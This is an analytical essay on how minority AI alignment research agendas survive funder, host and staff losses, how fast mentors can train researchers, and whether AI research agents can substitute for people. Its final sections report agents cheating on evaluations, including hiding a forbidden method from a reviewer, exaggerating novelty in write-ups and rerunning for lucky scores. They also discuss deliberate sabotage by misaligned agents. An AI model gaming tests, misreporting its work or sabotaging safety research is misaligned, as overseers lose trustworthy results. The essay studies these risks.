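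The organization's structure protects the agendas least against the loss of their funder. Every division currently depends on Coefficient Giving, so losing it would be the common shock from the earlier closure calculation, in which adding institutions with the same funder hardly helped. If 60 people cost an average of $600,000 a year each, including computing, the guaranteed $108 million would last three years. Both the headcount and the cost per person are guesses, but if they are roughly right, the organization will need another large grant before 2030. Its founders intend to raise money from several sources once they can show results, but until then the agendas will depend on one funder.

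The merger has also made different agendas depend on the same organization. In 2025 a crisis at Timaeus would not have affected AISI's theorists or the former MIRI researchers. Now the failure of one organization could interrupt work on singular learning theory, agent foundations and asymptotic guarantees at the same time. This is a drawback for agendas meant as a reserve in case the favoured approaches fail together.

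For agent foundations, though, the alternative was a group of individuals on short grants, many of them from one donor. Salaried posts on a team of five are clearly better over the next few years. In singular learning theory, Timaeus gave up more because it already had a team and three listed funders, but those funders were giving it far less money. Both agendas are probably at less risk than before over three years, but may be at more risk over fifteen.

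Resolution does several things that would limit the damage if it failed. It intends to publish openly and quickly by default, has a small budget for grants to researchers elsewhere, and promises to speak up for smaller organizations with funders. But its founders admit that too few experienced researchers are available to start new organizations, and that Resolution may worsen the shortage by hiring them. These agendas most need a second employer, and Resolution's success in recruiting could make one harder to create.

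Its independence from AI companies does remove one risk, because no product can compete with its researchers for computing power. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, welcomed the launch in *Import AI 461* partly because outsiders are free to raise the alarm about what those companies are doing.

### How these agendas fail, and what helps

Leaders changed their minds at both MIRI and DeepMind, with very different consequences. An agenda can survive such a change almost unharmed if other organizations employ people to work on it. Otherwise, all of its researchers have to find new jobs at once. These decisions can be correct, so the researchers shouldn't be able to prevent them. But the agenda needs enough independence that people who still believe in the work can continue it if they persuade someone to fund it.

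The host organization may also close or gradually deprive the work of resources. The Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI's team both lasted more than three years after their growth was first restricted. Researchers in that position could use the time to set up a second host while they still have salaries, as the institute's governance group did. The OpenAI researchers did not have that long, because their team was less than a year old when it ended.

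Funding can disappear without warning. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt, and the charitable fund it supported, a large donor to AI safety, collapsed within days. Researchers who depended on that fund lost grants they had expected, regardless of their employers' opinion of them. None of the three closures in 2024 is an example of this.

Key people may also leave for better jobs. AISI's Alignment Team lost several of its leading members to Resolution, which helped their research but left AISI with fewer people who could do it. Resolution could lose people the same way. It pays well above what nonprofits and universities usually pay, but says it won't match the equity that AI companies offer.

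The table sets out how much each kind of protection would probably help, judging from these cases.

| Protection | Leaders change their minds | Host closes | Funder leaves | Key people leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second employer | A great deal | A great deal | Only if it has other funding | Somewhat, by keeping other experts in work |
| A second funder | A little | A little, by paying for a new home | A great deal | Hardly at all |
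| Money that moves with the team | A great deal, while it lasts | A great deal, while it lasts | Somewhat, if already paid | Hardly at all |
| Several people able to lead | Somewhat | Somewhat | Hardly at all | A great deal |
| Open publication | Preserves results | Preserves results | Preserves results | Preserves results |

The MIRI researchers had the fourth of these protections and part of the fifth. A few people outside the team also cared enough to look for money and a legal home, and the researchers were willing to accept insecure work. Volunteers and personal sacrifice kept the agenda going for two years, but a researcher with children or an expiring visa might not have been able to wait that long.

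Funding that follows a team to a new host seems the most neglected option. MIRI considered something like it in 2024, when it discussed keeping the group as a sponsored project with restricted funds. A funder could require it in advance by assigning part of a grant to a named team, which could take any unspent money to another host. At $200,000 per person per year, paying five researchers for two years would cost $2 million, or 1.25 percent of Resolution's grant.

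## How fast a small community can train new researchers

An agenda with enough money can rent offices and hire engineers within months. New researchers take longer because someone who already knows the agenda has to train them, and a small agenda may have only a handful of such people. If a funder wanted the agenda to grow quickly, the number of mentors could limit how fast it grew, no matter how many people applied.

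### How five mentors become a hundred

Suppose an agenda starts with five mentors. Each takes two trainees a year, half of the trainees stay in the agenda, and those who stay can mentor after two years. Each mentor therefore adds one new mentor a year, after a two-year delay, so the number of mentors in any year is the sum of the numbers in the previous two years. There are still five mentors in year 1, because nobody has finished training, and then 10, 15, 25, 40, 65 and 105 in years 2 to 7.

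How soon an agenda is ready to expand depends almost entirely on how many mentors it starts with. Five mentors can take only 20 trainees in the first two years, while twenty can take 80. An agenda that starts with twenty mentors reaches 100 researchers in year 4, three years sooner than one that starts with five.

If *s* is the share of trainees who stay and *d* is the number of years before they can mentor, the number of mentors in year *t* is

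*M*(*t*) = *M*(*t* − 1) + 2*s* × *M*(*t* − *d*).

The table starts with five mentors in every row.

| Share who stay | Years before they can mentor | Mentors in year 2 | Year 4 | Year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 | 20 | 80 | 640 |
| Half | 2 | 10 | 25 | 105 |
| A quarter | 2 | 8 | 14 | 35 |
| A tenth | 2 | 6 | 8 | 13 |
| Half | 4 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| A quarter | 4 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Half | 6 | 5 | 5 | 15 |

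Doubling the training time from two years to four reduces the number of mentors in year 7 more than halving the share who stay does. The top row is unrealistic after the first few years, since a small agenda would run out of suitable recruits long before it had 640 mentors. All the rows also assume no mentors leave. If one in ten left each year, the 105 would be about 75.

Rapid growth also means new mentors do much of the teaching. Of the 105 mentors in year 7, 65 would have been mentoring for less than two years. If trainees usually understand a little less than the people who taught them, as in Henrich's model, an agenda growing this fast could lose skill while its headcount grew.

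### What training programmes record

The best data come from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers to AI safety with experienced researchers for about three months. MATS's *Summer 2026* announced a programme of 120 fellows and 100 mentors, or 1.2 fellows per mentor. MATS planned three programmes for 2026, so a mentor who joined two would have slightly more than two trainees a year, close to the number in the example. However, MATS co-director Ryan Kidd said in a January 2026 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, that about 75 percent of fellows stay on for at least six more months. Mentors who are still working with earlier fellows have less time for new ones.

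There is no shortage of applicants. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the numbers for summer 2026. Applicants could choose more than one research track, so some appear in both of the last two columns.

| Stage | All applicants | Chose theory | Chose empirical research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 687 | 1,683 |
| Reached the final stage | 804 | 229 | 638 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group | 189 | 75 | 147 |
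| Offered a place | 126 | 36 | 107 |

MATS put the 63 people whom mentors ranked but it could not place on a waiting list. Applicants who had chosen theory made up 31 percent of all applicants but 62 percent of the waiting list (39 of 63). Theory mentors may therefore have found more good candidates than they had room for. This is uncertain because applicants could choose more than one track, so someone on the list who chose theory could have been ranked only by an empirical group.

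Across AI safety as a whole, more people are also willing to mentor than MATS, the largest programme, can use. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied to mentor at MATS and asked for 223 fellows in total, when it expected to take 80. In a comment on Kidd's *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025), MATS put its acceptance rate for mentors at 27 percent for the following winter, down from 100 percent in 2022. Good mentors could still be scarce, since MATS has outside advisers rate the applicants and mostly accepts those who score at least seven out of ten.

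Small agendas are more exposed to these decisions because they have few mentors. Another commenter on the post accused MATS of dropping almost all the mentors who worked on the real technical problems of alignment. Kidd replied that this referred to two people, that both did important research, and that experts in their field and former fellows had informed the decision. The two could still teach, but they no longer got students through MATS. If an agenda has four mentors and a programme drops two, its intake from that programme could fall by half even if all four still work on the agenda.

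MATS reports that 75 percent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That is higher than the half in the example, but it measures retention in the whole field rather than in one agenda. A fellow who trains in agent foundations and then joins a company's monitoring team has left the agenda but still counts toward the 75 percent.

MATS reports that around 10 percent of its alumni have co-founded an AI safety organization, which may be a better guide to the share who become mentors. Two of these organizations, Timaeus and Simplex, pursue theoretical agendas. Jesse Hoogland, who leads Timaeus, spent two consecutive MATS programmes in a group studying deceptive AI. According to MATS, he became interested during that time in how AI systems develop in training. If one trainee in ten becomes a mentor, a community that starts with five mentors has only 13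 by year 7. The true share could well be higher, because many people mentor without founding an organization.

It is also hard to predict who will do well. In several years of MATS selection data, applications explained between 8 and 34 percent of the variation in how mentors later rated fellows, depending on the cohort (MATS, 2026). A standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did. An agenda that needs two future leaders will probably have to train many more people.

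People disagree about whether MATS has kept up its quality while growing. One commenter on Kidd's post thought the typical participant had become steadily weaker, and that by the end of the programme half of them couldn't explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence. Someone who had attended an early and a later cohort guessed that quality had fallen slightly, but remembered more very weak participants in the early one. Kidd answered that mentors' ratings, job placements and coding scores had all risen. In the 2026 analysis, average mentor ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of ten over four cohorts, which supports neither a rise nor a fall. But mentors were rating work on their own projects, which a fellow can do well without understanding why the project matters.

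### Are research leads the scarce input?

In *Parallelizing AI alignment research*, Kidd (2023) argued that the field mainly lacked research leads, who can decide which problem is worth solving, explain how a solution would reduce the danger, and direct others. Research contributors and engineers are easier to find or train. Practical machine learning courses can expand quickly because ordinary machine learning tutors can teach them and are plentiful, but a future lead needs time with an alignment researcher who knows a lot that isn't written down.

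His evidence was a few cases. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, had shrunk partly because it couldn't hire or train more research managers. MIRI had barely hired for a long time, but took on five people immediately after one suitable lead joined. These are an insider's anecdotes, but the MIRI case suggests that the money and applicants were already available.

Kidd made much the same argument in the January 2026 interview. Some managers at AI companies already supervised 10 to 20 people, so their teams wanted recruits who could soon manage others. He has an interest in this conclusion, since MATS exists to produce such people. But Resolution's founders, who have no training programme to promote, see a similar shortage.

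A shortage of leads in large agendas may not help small ones. MATS interviewed 31 senior people about whom they wanted to hire, and they most wanted researchers who advance an existing agenda through experiments. Kidd said that almost nobody hires people whose strength is inventing new lines of research, and that such people usually end up running their own organizations. A promising theorist may therefore have to learn to manage a nonprofit before they can train anyone.

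### How quickly can outside experts convert?

The opposing view is that experienced mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists can move into alignment quickly. They already know how to do research, and many have supervised students, so they might skip most of the training a 22-year-old needs. The string theory revival of 1984 is a good precedent, because physicists from neighbouring fields could contribute within months.

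Iliad, an umbrella organization for applied mathematics in alignment, has built its training around this idea. It offers a month-long introduction for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science, which can lead to a three-month mentored fellowship. In August 2026, it added three more fellowships of 11 to 14 weeks, citing the number and quality of its applicants (Iliad, 2026).

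*Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* was a shorter programme that gave researchers with doctorates or similar experience six weeks to develop a proposal with a mentor. PIBBSS, which runs fellowships for people from other disciplines, hoped this would lead to 6 to 24 months of independent funding. The organizers evidently thought six weeks could be enough for a trained scientist to produce a credible plan, though a researcher at that stage is still far from able to train others.

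The most prominent convert, Jacob Tsimerman, went from a first paper on AI risk to the scientific leadership of an institute in little more than a year. He won the Fields Medal in July 2026 for work in number theory. BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he had co-written a paper in 2025 on ways AI could kill most or all of humanity, and that he announced after the award that he was leaving the University of Toronto to work on safety at OpenAI. By September he had instead co-founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), according to Jackson's German newspaper interview, *Ich habe Angst um unsere Sicherheit* ("I am afraid for our safety").

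That is much weaker evidence of how fast an eminent mathematician can learn an alignment agenda than of how fast one can change jobs. MAISI plans to hire dozens of theorists from mathematics, computer science, physics and other fields, with an initial $10 million from Coefficient Giving. Its first research semester begins in January 2027, so no one will know for some time how quickly the new hires become productive.

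Daniel Murfet's move from pure mathematics to Timaeus is a more relevant case, but he helped create the agenda he now leads, so his career can't show how long it takes to learn an agenda from someone else. Neither of these two well-known career changes provides a training time for the table.

How much an expert has to learn probably depends on the agenda. A MATS group working on heuristic explanations asks fellows for mathematics at the level of a strong undergraduate. Agent foundations needs a rarer combination of philosophical and mathematical skill. MATS says a fellow's fit for Abram Demski's group is roughly proportional to "philosophical skill times mathematical skill". An excellent mathematician with no philosophy might struggle to see which assumptions and theorems are useful. Iliad, by contrast, selects applicants by estimated mathematical strength (Iliad, 2026).

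Fewer mathematicians may also be willing to switch to alignment research than AI's progress in mathematics would suggest. Tsimerman expects AI to outperform professional mathematicians very soon and has used his fame to steer people towards AI safety. But Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than 20 mathematicians in July 2026. To the reporter's surprise, many were optimistic about what AI would do for their own work, which gives them little reason to leave mathematics.

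### Resolution and people who still need a mentor

Resolution does not hire people who still need substantial mentoring. This policy matters more because Resolution employs several of the researchers best able to train them. It makes sense over two or three years, because a mentor who trains a beginner loses research time immediately and gains a capable colleague only later, by which time the founders think superintelligence may have arrived.

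Resolution's founders would regret any loss of opportunities for early-career researchers, because they expect new ideas to become more valuable if AI can automate more of their testing. They also say that healthy fields have historically had a lot of contact between generations. They have asked for suggestions, including ways to create positions like postdoctoral fellowships for younger researchers with their own agendas, and are talking to organizations that focus on training.

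Their researchers can also teach elsewhere. Demski, for example, was a mentor for MATS in autumn 2026. By default, each fellow in his group would get an hour alone with him and a two-hour group meeting every week, or 10 hours of individual teaching and 20 hours in a group over the ten-week programme. Fellows at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) work in its Berkeley offices and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research, or roughly 100 hours over ten weeks. ARC's arrangement looks better suited to passing on tacit knowledge, but it requires an employer that can take on beginners.

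Part-time teaching of this kind is probably enough to keep bringing in some newcomers. It is less clear whether it can train people to lead the work, especially since MATS expects theory to take longer than experiments and expects many theory fellows to continue their projects after the programme ends.

### Doctorates and journals

A doctorate gives a student years with a supervisor rather than weeks, usually three or four in Britain and five or six in the United States. Most graduates then need a few more years to get a post in which they can supervise doctoral students. If the whole process takes eight years, an agenda that started with five professors would still have five in year 7. Universities are therefore nearly useless for rapid expansion. They are more useful for replacing researchers who leave over fifteen years, partly because a professor's salary doesn't normally depend on the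 funders who pay for the rest of alignment research.

Nobody seems to have counted the professors who supervise students in minority alignment agendas. The editors and advisers that the peer-reviewed Alignment Journal announced in September 2026 give a rough indication. They include professors at Carnegie Mellon, MIT, Stanford and University College London, whose subjects range from game theory to the mathematics of deep learning. But Vanessa Kosoy and Murfet, two editors who lead minority agendas, both work outside universities. Murfet's departure from Melbourne gave singular learning theory a full-time research leader, but left it with one fewer tenured professor who could supervise doctorates.

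Students can sometimes put together a similar education from several places. One student in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* has two supervisors at Carnegie Mellon, has been through MATS twice, and studies how groups of AI systems coordinate. This route depends on professors willing to supervise a neighbouring subject, who should be easier to find for work on neural networks than for agent foundations.

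Researchers disagree about how much it matters that so much alignment work happens outside universities and journals. The main argument for working outside them is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organization Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time in AI. Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* reports that MAISI also intends to bypass peer review to publish quickly.

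The disadvantages fall mostly on newcomers. The Alignment Journal points out that workshop papers don't count as formal publications for an academic career, and that experts get little credit for reviewing work on online forums. A student who has published only forum posts will find it hard to become a professor and train the next group of students. Newcomers are also harder to recruit. Alex Altair, who leads the agent foundations group Dovetail, told Transformer that it is much easier to take on somebody he already knows than to vet a stranger. Recruiting acquaintances saves a small team time, but it tends to keep an agenda within one social circle.

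In 2023 David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, listed the reasons that safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing in the usual places. One was that everybody they wanted to talk to already worked with them. That is reasonable until some of those people leave and their successors need what the group never wrote down.

No study has compared the later careers of people trained inside and outside universities, so the harm to succession is plausible but unmeasured. It would matter little to a funder who wants a reserve for five years, since fellowships are faster than doctorates and forum posts are faster than journals. Over fifteen years, a few professors and a respectable place to publish could determine whether an agenda can replace its mentors. The new journal may also save newcomers from repeating failed attempts to formalize an idea, because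 it invites papers that explain why such attempts failed.

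## Whether AI research agents reduce the number of people needed

AI research agents are language models that can plan a project, run code and write up the results with little supervision. If they could replace trained researchers, the shortage of mentors would matter less and an agenda might survive with fewer people. So far they are good at supplying the labour an agenda needs when it expands. There is much less evidence that they can keep an agenda's knowledge usable without its experts, and hardly any that they can train people to lead the work.

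### Theorems in hours

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. They include a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard problems. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* also lists a proposed solution to a problem about operator algebras open since the 1940s. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) counts 372 families of related results. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

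That average leaves out the failures. If each family answers one problem, and failed attempts took as much computing as successful ones, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing per success, which is still very little for a research result. The model makes mistakes. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and has revised 14 others. About 42 percent of the main results had a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

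Less than a month earlier, OpenAI's agents had produced a computer-checked proof that a smoothly flowing fluid can develop a singularity in finite time. The proof addresses the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Romanian news agency Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the work took about 88 hours, plus 17 hours for the Lean version. People outside the AI companies can do similar work on a smaller scale. The Decoder reports that a researcher used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to disprove a 30-year-old conjecture about a standard statistical method in 90 minutes.

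A three-person agenda with a list of clearly stated conjectures could therefore get far more done than it could have a few years ago, but how much more depends on how much of the work is proving things. If a theorist spends 40 percent of the time on proofs and the rest on finding definitions, choosing problems and judging results, instant proofs would raise output by two-thirds. If proofs took 80 percent of the time, output would be five times as high. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi cites an outside estimate that AI has made research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps up to 3 times.

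Higher output per person also doesn't make people less likely to leave. If agents let two researchers do what six used to do, a funder may decide to pay for only two. At the one-in-ten yearly departure rate used earlier, the chance of losing everyone within five years would rise from 0.5 percent to 17 percent.

### Alignment research with a score

Agents have also done well at alignment research when they had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set teams of five agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each behaviour, the agents had up to 48 hours to improve results on three to five benchmarks, with about half an hour of training per attempt. Their top methods for all ten behaviours also improved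 results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

Twenty-eight safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience took up to eight hours each to propose methods for seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. This comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers couldn't test or revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. In a fairer comparison, 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea performed about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. Expert direction may therefore add little when anyone can measure success.

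The agents kept returning to popular methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their attempts used the same basic technique, and on power-seeking 95 percent used another, both following the dominant literature. That is a reasonable way to improve a score, but a minority agenda is valuable partly because it is different. A funder who replaced the agenda's researchers with agents might pay for more of the favoured approach.

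### Where agents fall short

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that had no score. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers, then asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as conference reviewers would. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to one of Resolution's five areas. The other was about how to detect when the data going into a certain kind of model has changed. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and a separate budget for computing.

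The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with hypotheses much like the authors' own early ideas, then discarded them after small, weak experiments. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never started over, though both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. After a few of its own detectors failed, one agent concluded that no detector could exist.

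We can't learn much from two rejections about how often agents fail. If agents succeeded on 78 percent of such questions, they would still fail twice in a row about one time in twenty. The graders also knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the organizers were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. However, GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with it.

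*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave agents a score to improve but required them to invent a new training method. The method had to be as good as one that human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable's achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and both exaggerated in their write-ups how new their work was.

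Chen's agents could succeed by adapting published techniques, while Epoch's had to match an idea they hadn't seen. That probably explains much of the difference, and a minority agenda needs both kinds of work.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on real tasks from Epoch's work. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation that cost about $100,000, concluded that agents work more like engineers optimizing a product than like independent researchers. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied agents that create benchmarks and found that people are still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas.

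*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. In a system called Station, several agents chose their own directions on questions with no clear measure of progress. They rediscovered known findings and made some new ones. On one task, the rediscovery rate was 75.8 percent, but fell to 57.9 percent without the system's supervisor and a step for reflecting on progress. Some apparent limits of agents may therefore come from how people organize them.

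### Mistakes that reviewers miss

More capable agents might still need experts to check their work. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. They support this with reasoning rather than an experiment. Two of the paper's four authors later helped found Resolution.

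Some research tasks, such as proving a stated theorem, have a clear standard of success. People are systematically bad at judging work on other tasks, such as deciding whether a safety test on a weak model provides any evidence about a superintelligent one. Developers train agents partly on human approval, which discourages only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that no human would, so reviewers may not think to look for them.

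AI research agents can also make correlated errors. Ten papers might each offer evidence that a new model is safe, but if the same AI system wrote them all, they could share a false assumption and all be wrong. Later experiments expose such mistakes in most sciences, but in alignment, people might discover them only after releasing a dangerous system.

Human researchers make correlated mistakes too. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely believed that light travels through an invisible aether. Nobody has measured how much worse the problem is with agents. But the argument does show why making research easier to produce increases the demand for people who can judge it. If an expert needed two days to assess each of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts, six experts would be busy for about a year. Lean can shorten that work by checking the proofs, but the experts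 would still have to judge whether the theorems matter.

### Resolution's bet on theory

Resolution shares many of these worries but argues that theoretical research is well suited to automation. Its founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" when people have to decide which automated work is promising. A theory also makes predictions that experiments can test, so agents' work has to pass two checks. In a later post, Resolution adds that theory has more sources of ground truth than research that only tries to raise a benchmark score.

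But these checks can't show whether a definition is the right one. Suppose a researcher calls an AI system's successor trustworthy if it never takes an action that the original system would have rejected. This definition is useless because a successor that does nothing satisfies it, but Lean could still verify many theorems that use it.

Resolution's founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. People learn to do this, and to judge which theorems and experiments are worth pursuing, through long experience and close mentoring. The founders believe machines can acquire this tacit knowledge too, but that today's models have less of it than the best researchers. They plan to have experienced people direct a large amount of automated work and to collect data from which models could learn better judgment. They aren't confident this will work in time.

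Chen's finding that human direction made no difference is weak evidence against this plan, because Chen's agents had benchmarks, which agent foundations mostly lacks. The failures in Kirgis's test are closer to what Resolution expects. Models' judgment could improve as quickly as their mathematics has, but the improvement would be harder to detect, because the people best able to notice it are the experts the agents would replace.

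### Can agents train newcomers?

There seems to be no test of whether a person can learn to lead an alignment agenda from an AI tutor. The nearest evidence is about whether a model helps people finish a task. In an Anthropic exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 people working on a phage problem said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. But Anthropic also found that the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work and misjudged which technical details mattered, according to the system card that thezvi quotes. Newcomers particularly need a mentor's help with those judgments.

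Agents could still save mentors time by explaining papers and checking routine proofs. If agents let each mentor in the earlier example take four trainees a year instead of two, the agenda would reach 105 mentors in five years instead of seven. Agents may also make training harder, by taking over the easier problems that students used to practise on and leaving mentors with less reason to take on a beginner.

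### Restarting an agenda from its papers

If agents could rebuild an agenda from its written record, a funder could stop paying its researchers and store the papers until they were needed. No one appears to have tried this with a whole agenda, but Owen and Bye report a small version. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper on the human training method before they attempted Epoch's task. Astra reconstructed part of the method and got the highest score, but fell short of the original. Fable 5.1 gave up on reproducing the method after several failed experiments. Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

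That was one method with a full description and a clear score, and an agenda of half-finished ideas should be harder to restart. On the other hand, agents benefit from a written record. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research from one run on sycophancy, the agents achieved 20.7 percent of the possible improvement instead of 29.4 percent, though a single run could easily be misleading.

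A fair trial would use an agenda that has stopped but whose former members are still available. They could choose 20 tasks, such as extending a result, finding a known error, picking the most promising open problem or recognizing a dead end. The grading could follow *Into the Unknown* (2026), which collected 15 open problems from 10 scientists and had experts set the research directions and grading criteria. For another kind of task, Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents the notes, code and meeting records of a completed project and seeing whether they can continue it as well as people can.

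Unpublished work would be best for the trial, because the answers shouldn't be in the models' training data. MIRI's engineering-heavy research might be suitable if MIRI agreed to share its records. Since MIRI's president considered that work largely a failure, the trial could also test whether agents notice what went wrong.

Four teams would attempt every task:

| Team | Published papers and code | Private notes and logs | Help from a former member |
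|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with the public record | Yes | No | No |
| Agents with the full record | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agents with an expert | Yes | Yes | Two hours a week |
| Human newcomers using agents | Yes | Yes | No |

An editor would put all the answers in the same style, and former members who hadn't helped any team would then grade them without knowing who had written them. Kirgis's graders did not have that protection against bias. Researchers who had never worked on the agenda should grade the answers too, because a real restart might have no former members left, and it matters whether outsiders can tell good work from bad.

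At $3,000 per task, model use for the three teams of agents would cost $180,000, less than the $200,000 a year assumed earlier for one researcher. Experts' time would be harder to find, since grading all 80 answers once, at two days per answer, would take 160 working days.

If the agents with only the public record did as well as those with an expert, letting that agenda go dormant would look reasonable. If they failed all 20 tasks, the true success rate of those models would be unlikely to exceed about 14 percent. If private notes accounted for most of the difference, funders could pay departing researchers to write down what they know. The trial would be worth repeating as models improve, but a funder who dismisses the researchers in the hope of a better result later may be unable to rehire them.

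### When the agents may be misaligned

Some research agents already cheat. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, got very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it counted cheating. If cheating counted as failure, Sol had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 11 hours. If it counted as success, the figure was more than 270 hours, according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*. Chen's monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most were reruns in the hope of a lucky score, but in a few cases an agent tried to hide a forbidden method from the reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this sort, so cheating seems to depend on the task and the model.

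These agents mostly acted to get better scores. A misaligned agent with longer-term goals could do more harm by steering researchers away from a method that would expose it, or by leaving a subtle flaw in a safety argument. Bowkis and colleagues treat deliberate sabotage as separate from the honest mistakes they discuss.

Sabotage by AI agents is especially worrying for an agenda held in reserve. A funder would probably restart it because the favoured alignment methods had failed, and developers would have used the same methods to train the agents meant to carry it out. An older, more trusted model could do some of the work, and Lean could check its proofs. But people would still have to choose the definitions and decide whether the results were good, without relying on the suspect models' judgment.
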